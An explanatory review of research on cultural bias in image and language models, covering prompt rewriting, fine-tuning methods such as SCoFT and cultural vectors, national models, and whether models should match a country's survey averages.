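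A system can try to recognise prompts that should not be diversified, but it will make mistakes in both directions. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts about people, 950 leave their appearance open and 50 specify a historical or cultural setting that determines it. A rule that diversifies everything can make all 50 of those pictures inaccurate. A filter that recognises 90% of the 50, but also mistakes 5% of the open prompts for exceptions, leaves only five at risk of an inaccurate picture. However, about 48 open prompts, such as requests for a footballer or a dog walker, then get the old, narrow default. Making the filter more or less strict reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

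The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that audits commonly find trade-offs between fidelity and fairness. Fairness aims can also conflict with each other. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight image models and three methods of reducing bias, and found that correcting bias in one demographic attribute skewed others.

### Different faces, same festival

Culture shows in buildings, food, furniture and activities as well as in people, so a rule that rewrites prompts to vary skin tone can still produce images of veterinarians in American clinics.

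The GDELT Project (2023), which monitors news around the world, similarly argued that companies had tuned commercial image models to show varied people for "doctor" or "CEO" but had done little about how they depicted other countries. It criticised the stereotyped results of a prompt for an inspirational picture of Turkey, but that prompt asked for "the nation's symbolism, history and imagery", so some national markers were to be expected.

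*T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it tested both kinds of variety in the same system. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 15 pictures for each of five prompts. For a magazine cover showing "the most beautiful person in the world", the people were divided almost evenly among four ethnic groups. For "People celebrating a festival in India", all 15 pictures showed Holi or Diwali, and all were accurate by the study's measure.

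The even split covers only four of the six ethnic groups on the researchers' list. The study reports a divergence of 0.063 from equal shares, where 0 means perfectly equal. Counting all six groups would give at least 0.4, so the calculation must have left out the two that never appeared. Gemini's images were also far from balanced for another prompt, where all 15 surgeons were women.

Fifteen pictures are too few to show that Gemini never draws other festivals. If 18% of its festival pictures showed other festivals, a set of 15 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Jaiswal and colleagues credit Gemini's safety training for the variety of faces, but Gemini also differs in many other ways from the three small open models they compared it with. The comparison does show that a system can vary the faces for one prompt and still draw a very narrow range of festivals for another.

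### Refining prompts with a knowledge graph

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes a more elaborate way to rewrite prompts. The researchers built a knowledge graph, a database of about 1,200 short facts, each linking two things. Some facts record stereotypes about occupations and groups, some contradict those stereotypes, and others describe non-Western clothing, concepts and practices. For each prompt, the system gives GPT-4o the five most relevant facts, and GPT-4o rewrites the prompt. GPT-4o then scores the new version for bias and cultural fit. If the score is too low, or the meaning has changed too much, the system tries again, up to five times.

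The team tested this on 100 prompts about 50 occupations from an American government list. A classifier sorted the faces in the pictures into seven racial groups, and the team calculated the effective number of groups:

ENS = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is each group's share of the faces. Like the Vendi score, the formula gives 7 for seven equal groups and 1 for a single group.

| Image system | Original prompts | Refined prompts |
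|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.56 | 2.82 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| Zimage | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SD Lightning | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 3.19 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 | 3.52 |

The method increased racial variety in the four systems that started with the least and reduced it in the three that started with the most. The paper also lists GPT-5-image, but its figures are all identical to GPT-Image-1's, which suggests a copying error.

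The researchers suspect that some systems' built-in diversity measures conflict with the refined prompts. A simpler explanation may be that a refined prompt can describe one particular person. In the paper's example, the rewriting adds "male" and "middle-aged", and the team made ten pictures from each prompt. An image model that follows such a prompt will draw ten middle-aged men, even if it would have drawn a more varied group without those words. Results also differed by attribute. GPT-Image-1 lost racial variety, but its effective number of age groups rose from 3.25 to 4.41.

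The team measured only gender, race and age, and calls its claim about culture "indicative". The method may well have put more varied clothes and settings into the pictures, but the experiment doesn't show this. The experiment also didn't include a version in which GPT-4o rewrites the prompts without the graph, so it is unclear how much the 1,200 facts contribute.

### A wedding under three instructions

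Suppose another image model, given the prompt "a wedding", shows American weddings in 90% of its pictures, with white dresses and tiered cakes, and Indian weddings in the other 10%. Nine in ten of the Indian pictures show a lavish Hindu ceremony in a palace. A developer tries two instructions. One is "show diverse people". The other names a specific setting, which the system picks at random from a list of ten for each request. Two of the ten settings are in the United States, two are in India (a church in Kerala and a registry office in Delhi), and the other six are each in a different country.

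| Instruction | Country factor | Variety factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% United States, 10% India | American weddings look alike; nine in ten Indian ones are in palaces |
| "Show diverse people" | Unchanged | More varied faces, same kinds of wedding |
| List of ten settings | 20% United States, 20% India, 10% for each of six other countries | Half the Indian weddings are in a church, half in a registry office |

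With the instruction "show diverse people", the couple may be Black, East Asian or South Asian, but they still stand beside the same cake. The variety factor improves in one respect, because the pictures of American weddings show a wider range of the people who marry in the United States. An auditor who counted faces would see a large improvement, even though the pictures represent no more countries than before.

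A real model might not keep faces and settings so separate. If the rewritten prompt asks for "a South Asian couple", the model may also move the wedding to an Indian palace, which would change the country factor by adding more of the cliché. OpenAI found that when a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, DALL·E 3 tended to make the violinist beside him Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify her ethnicity. The word "African" did not have this effect.

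The list changes both factors, but the developer now decides them. The country factor is each country's share of the list, and someone has to justify including Poland but not Peru. The variety factor also depends on the entries. This list replaces the palace wedding with two other kinds of Indian wedding but leaves out the Hindu ceremonies that most Indian couples have. A longer list with sensible weights would help, but a model that draws a scene of mourning for Onam may also draw a wedding wrongly if that kind was rare in its training data. If a language model writes the list, it may well produce the same clichés as it does in ordinary prompt revision.

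### Survey answers as examples

Developers can add information about a country's values to a language model's prompt. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) used 237 statements based on the World Values Survey, each with a gap and two possible answers, such as whether religion is "important" or "unimportant". Before each statement they put five others, already completed with the majority answer in the chosen country. They covered five models and 14 languages, pairing each language with one country, but tested each model only in the languages it supports.

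A statement counted as misaligned if any of a model's ten answers differed from the national majority's. In English, with the United States as the target, adding the examples increased the number of matching answers for 51% to 73% of the misaligned statements, depending on the model, and reduced it for 8% to 31%. Across all the languages, the share of misaligned statements that improved ranged from 49% for BLOOMz in Urdu to 76% for Llama 3 in Romanian.

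Chance probably accounts for some of these gains. A model that gives the majority answer 90% of the time will be wrong at least once in ten tries on about two statements in three, and many of these would improve in another ten tries without any examples. Most of the improved statements lost 80% to 100% of their errors, but going from one wrong answer in ten to none already counts as 100%. Repeating the test without examples would show how much of the improvement came from the examples. Some of it probably did, because examples with similar wording helped more than random ones.

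The method's target also ignores minority views. If 55% of a country's people agree with a statement, a model counts as perfect when it agrees every time. In terms of the earlier formula, the examples move the answers towards the right country but remove the variety within it. Choenni and Shutova acknowledge this and suggest a softer target that would leave the model less certain where people are divided. They also describe their setting as somewhat artificial, since users rarely ask a chatbot to fill in survey statements.

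### Four ways to mention a country

Tao and colleagues found that cultural prompting brought GPT models closer to most countries but moved GPT-4o further from Finland. A test from July 2026, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, examined how much the wording of such an instruction matters. The researchers put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, in 13 pairings of a language with a country, such as Arabic with Jordan and Spanish with Mexico. The prompt either used the language alone, said "I am from Jordan", told the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, or asked how someone from Jordan would answer. The measure was

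gain = d(default answer, people's answers) − d(new answer, people's answers)

The distance d runs from 0 to 1, and the default answer is the model's reply in English with no country named. A positive gain means the instruction brought the model's answers closer to those of the people surveyed.

| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | Answer as if from… | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
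| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Writing in the local language barely changed the match or made it worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of naming the country worked about equally well. Gemini's figures are slightly less reliable because it gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the prediction questions.

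Even the best gains look small compared with the original distances. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction closed about 21% of its initial 0.343 distance from people's answers. No instruction could have closed the whole gap, because each model gave one answer per question while the people surveyed disagreed with each other. If 62% of a country says yes, a model that says yes is still 0.38 away. The models therefore achieved a larger share of the possible improvement than 21% suggests, though the paper doesn't calculate how much was possible.

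The gains were largest for countries far from the models' defaults. Predictions for Jordan improved most in three of the four models, while those for the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom improved little and got worse with Qwen. Religion was the easiest subject to predict, and trust in institutions was among the hardest. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust in India than Indians had reported, and missed the unusually high trust reported in China. The instructions seem to work best where a country differs from the default in a well-known way, though stereotypes that happen to be true would produce the same pattern.

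A prediction is also different from advice. A woman in Amman who asks whether to accept a job abroad may not want the answer that most Jordanians would give. The prediction could still help a chatbot anticipate her family's objections, but the test doesn't measure how well models would do this.

### Asking the user instead

Whoever writes an instruction in advance has to guess what users want, so a system could ask users instead. When someone types "a wedding", it could ask where the wedding takes place and what kind of ceremony it is. The answers would establish which country to show, so nobody would have to decide what share of weddings should be Polish. The benefit can be large, since people in the 2023 rating study gave pictures much higher scores when the prompt named their country.

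Guessing can also get in the way of users who know what they want. Popular AI describes a study summarised by Microsoft Research in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target pictures. Automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on this task. Reproducing a picture is an extreme case, because the user has every detail in mind from the start. Someone who wants a quick illustration for a slide may be happy to let the system choose the details and annoyed by questions.

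Asking the user does little for variety, however. A user who answers "India" may still get the palace every time, and one who doesn't know India well may not notice or may think it typical. For language models, even knowing the country may not be enough. Telling GPT-5.4 "I am from Jordan", or naming one of the other countries, improved its match by only 0.007, about a tenth of the gain from asking for a prediction. Also, only the person who types the prompt is asked. If that person is making an advert or a textbook, the people in the picture and most of those who will see it have no say.

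Systems that generate pictures without a person typing each prompt have no user to ask, so they still need a default. When there is a user, a developer could show several different weddings and let the user choose. OpenAI says the thinking mode in Images 2.0 can already make several pictures from one prompt. Pictures of weddings in four countries would show the user that the prompt didn't specify a place, which a single American wedding would not. If two of the pictures showed different Indian weddings, the user would also see that naming India doesn't fully specify the wedding. Making four pictures would take more computing time than making one, and the approach would work only if the model could draw all four weddings properly.

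## Do curated data and further training reduce the bias?

A model that never learned what the festival of Onam looks like can't draw it properly, whatever the prompt. Developers can fill such gaps by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning can also change what a model shows or says by default. But whoever chooses the data decides how the model portrays the culture, and a change meant for one country can alter the output for others.

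### Choosing the pictures

For *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) asked people who had lived in China, India, Korea, Mexico or Nigeria for at least five years to choose pictures of that country. Each person supplied and captioned 20 to 30 pictures, from Google searches or their own cameras, for a total of 150 to 200 per country. The pictures covered nine categories, such as architecture, food and religion, each split into traditional and modern.

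A model can easily memorise so few pictures without learning anything general from them. SCoFT, short for self-contrastive fine-tuning, therefore adds three terms to the usual training of Stable Diffusion:

1. The first term keeps the model's response to a hand-written caption close to its response to plainer, machine-written captions of the same picture. This discourages the model from tying one caption to one picture.
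2. For the second term, the software adds noise to a chosen picture, has the model remove it, and compares the result with the original by content, such as the objects shown, instead of pixel by pixel.
3. For the third term, the original Stable Diffusion draws the same scene with the same layout, from a plain caption followed by words such as "in Korea". Training then pulls the new model's picture towards the chosen one and away from the old model's version.

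The third term is

loss = max(d(new, chosen) − λ × d(new, old) + m, 0)

Here d measures how much two pictures differ in content, λ sets how much the old model's picture counts, and m is a safety margin. With λ = 1 and m = 0.2, if the new picture is 0.5 away from the chosen one and 0.4 away from the old model's, the loss is 0.3, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. If those distances are 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is zero and this term no longer changes the model.

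The method requires no advance list of stereotypes, but nobody checks whether the old model's pictures contain any. The chosen pictures are mostly real photographs, so the term may partly reward looking like a photograph.

To test the method, 51 people with at least five years' experience of one of the five countries ranked pictures from four versions of the model, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The table shows the average ranks.

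| Version | Fits the description | Represents the culture | Least stereotyped | Least offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Chosen pictures, first term | 2.57 | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| Chosen pictures, first two terms | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| Chosen pictures, all three terms | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

Pushing the model away from the old model's pictures improved the ranks about as much as the first round of fine-tuning did. Only the Indian participants preferred the version without this step. The four columns are nearly identical, so people may have ranked the pictures by general appeal and not judged stereotypes separately. The ranks also only compare the four pictures with each other, so even the top-ranked picture could be poor.

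SCoFT is designed for prompts that name a country. The team showed some pictures for "a photo of a person" that were more varied, but did not measure whether the default had changed. It also did not compare the variety of the new pictures with that of the original model's pictures, so the study provides little evidence about flattening.

*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger collection. Fanar is the Arabic AI platform of the Qatar Computing Research Institute, and its image generator is a fine-tuned version of FLUX.1-schnell. The team drew up a taxonomy of subjects, arranged from general to specific, that covers landmarks, dress, religious settings, ceremonies and daily life. They used AI to help turn it into more than 23,000 search terms, based partly on requests from Fanar's users. They limited the number of pictures per term so that popular subjects would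 not crowd out rare ones. They collected over two million pictures from Google Images and Flickr, and kept about 480,000 after removing poor-quality, irrelevant or indecent ones.

The Fanar team distinguishes knowledge, such as what Doha's Museum of Islamic Art looks like, from preference, such as whether a woman wears a hijab when the prompt doesn't mention one. The overview of Fanar lists direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, as part of the image generator. But the detailed account describes no such pairs for images. Instead, the system handles preferences by rewriting the user's prompt, so there is no evidence of what preference training contributed.

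Gemini scored one picture for each of 1,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100:

| System | Cultural compliance | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, before fine-tuning | 78.9 | 72.7 | 78.3 |
| Fanar 2.0 | 85.5 | 78.4 | 83.8 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | 85.2 | 96.9 | 92.6 |

The 6.6-point gain over FLUX matters more than the 0.3-point lead over ChatGPT. Both figures may be too high, because the team tried over 60 training configurations and used the same benchmark to guide its choice of data and settings. People reviewed the prompts, but only Gemini scored the pictures.

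### Adjusting the strength of a culture

After ordinary fine-tuning, a developer has either the old model or the new one. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, found a way to choose a point in between. A model consists of millions of numbers, called weights. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately for each country and subtracted the old weights from the new ones. The result is the country's cultural vector, τ:

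τ = weights after fine-tuning − weights before

weights in use = weights before + α × τ

If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, its entry in the vector is 0.10, and at strength α = 0.7 the model uses 0.57. To draw a greeting in Iran, the software adds Iran's vector, scaled by α, to the model's weights and then generates the picture from the prompt. Changing α requires no new training.

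For 16 countries, the team trained vectors on 100 pictures each of social activities, which three commercial image systems had generated. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Strength α | Cultural fit (higher is better) | Exaggeration (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 3.44 | 2.28 |
| 0.3 | 4.05 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 4.32 | 1.84 |
| 0.7 | 4.56 | 2.00 |
| 1 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 4.49 | 2.39 |
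| 2 | 1.38 | 4.61 |

At moderate strengths, the vectors made the pictures fit the culture better and exaggerate it less, so their effect went beyond adding national markers. A random change to the weights had almost no effect.

The vectors worked much less well on activities they had not been trained on. A score combining cultural fit, exaggeration and invented details rose from 3.75 to 4.46 on familiar activities, but only from 3.69 to 3.82 on ten held-out activities per country. Exaggeration got slightly worse. The vectors seem to have learned mainly how to draw particular activities in a country, and little that carries over to others.

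People from the countries concerned preferred vectors trained on AI pictures to vectors trained on real photographs in 62.1% of comparisons, possibly because web searches had returned irrelevant photographs. But a vector trained on AI pictures copies how the commercial systems depict Iran, including any mistakes. Two of the three systems came from OpenAI, and so did the judge, GPT-4o, which may have had some of the same mistakes. The human raters did not compare a country's own vector with the original model, so the main result depends on GPT-4o.

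Researchers compared the original model with a substitute for countries that have no training pictures, made by mixing the vectors of other countries and giving more weight to those with similar dress, objects and customs. The mixture ranked first in 10 of 11 countries.

### Gains for one country, losses for another

Malakouti and colleagues also found that using one country's vector for everyone can lower scores for other countries. Iran's vector raised the combined score for Iran from 3.31 to 3.89 and for Turkey from 2.64 to 3.12, but lowered it for China from 3.79 to 2.80 and for the United States from 3.92 to 2.48. A developer can avoid this by using the vector only when a prompt names Iran, but that doesn't help with prompts that name no country. Averaging the vectors of Iran, the United States and China removed the losses but cut Iran's gain from 0.58 to 0.14. An extra training term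 that protects the model's responses for other countries reduced the interference but did not eliminate it.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, found a similar trade-off in text. They asked models how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10, while the models played 63 groups of people defined by country, sex, age and education. They compared the answers with those in the World Values Survey:

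W = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, summed over k = 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. W is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and 1 if all the people's answers are 1 and all the model's answers are 10.

They then fine-tuned two models on survey answers from the five groups each had matched worst. Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion weights, was trained on 1,180 answers by Americans, and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B on 1,003 answers by Chinese people. None of the training questions covered religion, so the question about God tested the models on a new topic. Bielik's distance from its five groups fell by an average of 16.8%. Qwen's rose by an average of 13.9%, with increases for four of its five groups.

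Bielik's improvement with Americans on a new topic does not prove that it learned how they think. Its distance from the Slovak groups also fell, by 10%, but its distance from the Chinese groups rose by about 50%. Fine-tuning had made Bielik rate God as more important whichever group it was playing. This brought its answers closer to those of Americans and Slovaks, who are fairly religious on average, and further from those of the Chinese, over half of whom answer 1.

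Bielik's five worst groups were all American before fine-tuning and all Chinese people over 50 afterwards. The average change across the 58 groups it had not trained on was small and not statistically significant, so an audit that reported only this average would have missed the damage. The study tested only one question, so other questions may show a different pattern.

### Learning the values or learning the test

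In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) built training data for a single country, Sri Lanka. They asked 205 volunteers about 51 candidate values, such as hospitality and respect for elders, and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. They used GPT-5-Mini to search Sri Lankan news articles for these values and turn the matches into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports a value. They machine-translated these into Sinhala, then fine-tuned three models on 120,000 of the examples plus 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala.

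The test has 1,000 questions in English and Sinhala, built around the same 40 values. For each question, the model reads two statements and must say whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights.

| Model | Correct, both languages | Correct, Sinhala | Unusable answers |
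|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all weights | 61.0 → 86.3 | 49.1 → 80.1 | 18.2 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 61.0 → 79.0 | 49.1 → 84.1 | 18.2 → 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 64.5 → 73.6 | 56.3 → 73.5 | 13.8 → 1.2 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 73.4 → 56.9 | 65.5 → 40.8 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

Answers that don't choose any of the four options count as wrong. Among answers that did choose one, the larger Qwen model was right about 75% of the time both before and after training, so its whole gain may come from learning to answer in the required form. The smaller model, which had all its weights trained, improved from about 75% to 86%, which is harder to explain this way. But the team doesn't report results for a model trained only on the 50,000 general instructions, so the Sri Lankan examples may have contributed less than they appear to in the table.

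After fine-tuning, Aya-Expanse did worse on the test, which required choosing between statements, but it wrote the best English explanations for situations it had not seen. The fine-tuning had trained it to explain values, and this skill did not carry over to choosing between statements. Gemma 4 31B, a general model from Google, scored 95.3% without this training.

### A new official stereotype?

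Abbas and colleagues report as a success that Fanar more reliably shows men in Arab settings in a thobe (a long robe) and a ghutra (a headcloth). This may be right for a Qatari family scene, but the clothes are typical of the Gulf, and users in Beirut or Casablanca may also choose an Arabic platform. Alsudais found that commercial systems already show traditional clothing in most pictures of the Middle East and North Africa, so Fanar may be reinforcing an old cliché with a state institute's approval.

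The benchmark scores one picture per prompt and rewards correct clothing and modesty, so it can't penalise a model for dressing every man alike. A better check would be to generate a hundred pictures of "a man drinking tea" and ask people in several Arab countries how many of the men look like their neighbours.

A different risk with SCoFT is that its images may flatter the places they show. The buildings in them tend to look newer and better kept than those from the original model, which the team counts as less stereotyped. But residents who choose pictures for outsiders may well leave out poor streets, just as communities that train their own scorers may prefer a flattering picture to an accurate one.

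In the Sri Lankan data, every explanation takes the same positive stance, and the team removed outputs it considered "anti-cultural". A model can learn from these data that respect for elders is good, but it can learn little about what to do when that respect conflicts with independence, which the volunteers also endorsed. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't cover such conflicts well.

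### Do national models know their own country better?

Many governments and companies now build national language models, partly on the promise that these will reflect local culture. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested whether they do, using 100 to 227 questions in each of six languages, drawn from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. GPT-4o scored 87.6% on the Korean questions, while HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, scored 71.7%. GPT-4o also led the Thai model Typhoon by 27 points on the Thai questions. The Chinese model Qwen2-72B beat GPT-4o on the Chinese questions, by 85.3% to 81.7%, a lead of four to eight questions.

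Typhoon is a small model, so its size may explain much of the gap. Qwen2-7B, an even smaller model from China, scored the same as the small local models on their own countries' questions or one to two points lower. Local training gave those models little advantage over a general model of similar size.

Exam questions test facts, and a model can answer questions about a country's holidays correctly without reflecting its people's values. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones, mostly of similar size, on both values and customs. The Indian models matched Indians' answers no better than the global models did. On values, the average American's answers were closer to Indians' answers than any Indian model's were, and fine-tuning for India sometimes left a model further from Indian answers than the global model it was based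 on. Some of the tests were short, with 46 questions on Indian customs and 29 on etiquette. But the team also had 115 Indians write with AI suggestions, and suggestions from an Indian model also made their texts more Western or exotic.

One reason may be that many national models, like AceGPT, are built on foreign ones. Typhoon is built on Meta's Llama 3, and Fanar's language model is built on Google's Gemma 3. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of local material, especially for the first and longest stage of training.

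Training a model from scratch in its own country doesn't guarantee a better match either. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik and Xu, 2025) tested ten models on the values of 20 countries and found that even Chinese models matched the United States better than China. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found the same. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's study, Qwen3-4B was further from Chinese people's answers (0.436) than from those of Americans (0.348) or Slovaks (0.286). These distances need checking, because the paper describes Google's Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every group, which would put it at least 0.47 from the Chinese average of 2.8, but it reports a distance of 0.199.

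Test results also depend on the language of the test. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) covers about 80 models, including some adapted for Arabic, Greek, Persian and Polish. The models were generally better in English, which can hide what they know in other languages. For example, a model might score 10 points higher in English than in Greek on general questions, but only 4 points higher on questions about Greece. Relative to its general ability in each language, it has better access to knowledge about Greece in Greek. The study found such an advantage in nearly all models. Tests of national models should therefore use the local language, but general models have this advantage too, so it is not a particular reason to choose a national one.

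### Should a model match the national average?

Most of these projects count a model as improved when its answers move closer to a country's survey answers. The main argument for this is that it serves users more fairly. Any chatbot's answers rest on some assumptions about its users. In Colombo, the assumptions of most Sri Lankans will suit more users than those of Finns or Australians, which GPT models' defaults resemble. Muthugala and colleagues defend their 50% threshold on similar grounds. They argue that requiring two thirds would have risked losing values that many Sri Lankans hold but that vary by region, religion or age.

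Critics can point out that the threshold excluded democracy, endorsed by 10.7% of the volunteers, and anti-corruption, endorsed by 7.9%, from the 40 values. These figures are doubtful, since mass protests over economic collapse and corruption drove out Sri Lanka's president in 2022. The team also noticed that many people who called "political freedom" unimportant supported it when a question described a concrete situation. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to write better questions and find a better sample. Of the 205 volunteers, 162 were Sinhalese and only three were Burghers, a small minority of partly European descent.

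Even in a perfect survey, minorities would still be outvoted. Sri Lankans could answer this survey in Tamil, but the training data and the test exist only in Sinhala and English. The team plans to add Tamil, but a value held by most Tamils and few Sinhalese would still fall below the threshold.

The average can also misrepresent the majority. Suppose a country is split 60 to 40 on each of ten questions, and people's answers to different questions are unrelated. Only about 0.6% of people (0.6¹⁰) would side with the majority on all ten. Real opinions are related, so the true share would be higher, but a model that always gives the majority's answer may still match very few people's views. Czolgowski and Iyasele's training data have this problem within each group, because the data include only the group's most common answer.

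Supporters can answer that a model should match the whole spread of opinion, so if 60% of people would say yes to a question, the model should say yes in 60% of conversations. The minority view would then still appear in some conversations, but chance would decide which opinion each user got. Reporting how opinion is split would avoid this, but it wouldn't tell a user what to do.

Critics also worry that models matched to a country's average opinion will entrench the current majority view. A model trained on a survey from 2017 to 2022 will keep giving those answers as opinion changes, and users who disagree with the majority may take them for neutral advice. Supporters can reply that developers can retrain after each new survey, and that today's default models entrench foreign views instead. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model matched to a national average slows changes in opinion.

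The argument from fair service is strongest for everyday customs, such as whether to open a gift in front of the host, where a wrong guess does little harm and the user can correct it. It is much weaker for personal decisions, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, where the user's wishes matter more.

Developers could also let users choose between several viewpoints instead of offering only one. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, which does this with eleven sets of added weights, each trained to reflect a group defined by region, politics, gender or age. Users know which group's view they are getting because they chose it, but someone who picks their own group still gets its typical view, which they may not share.
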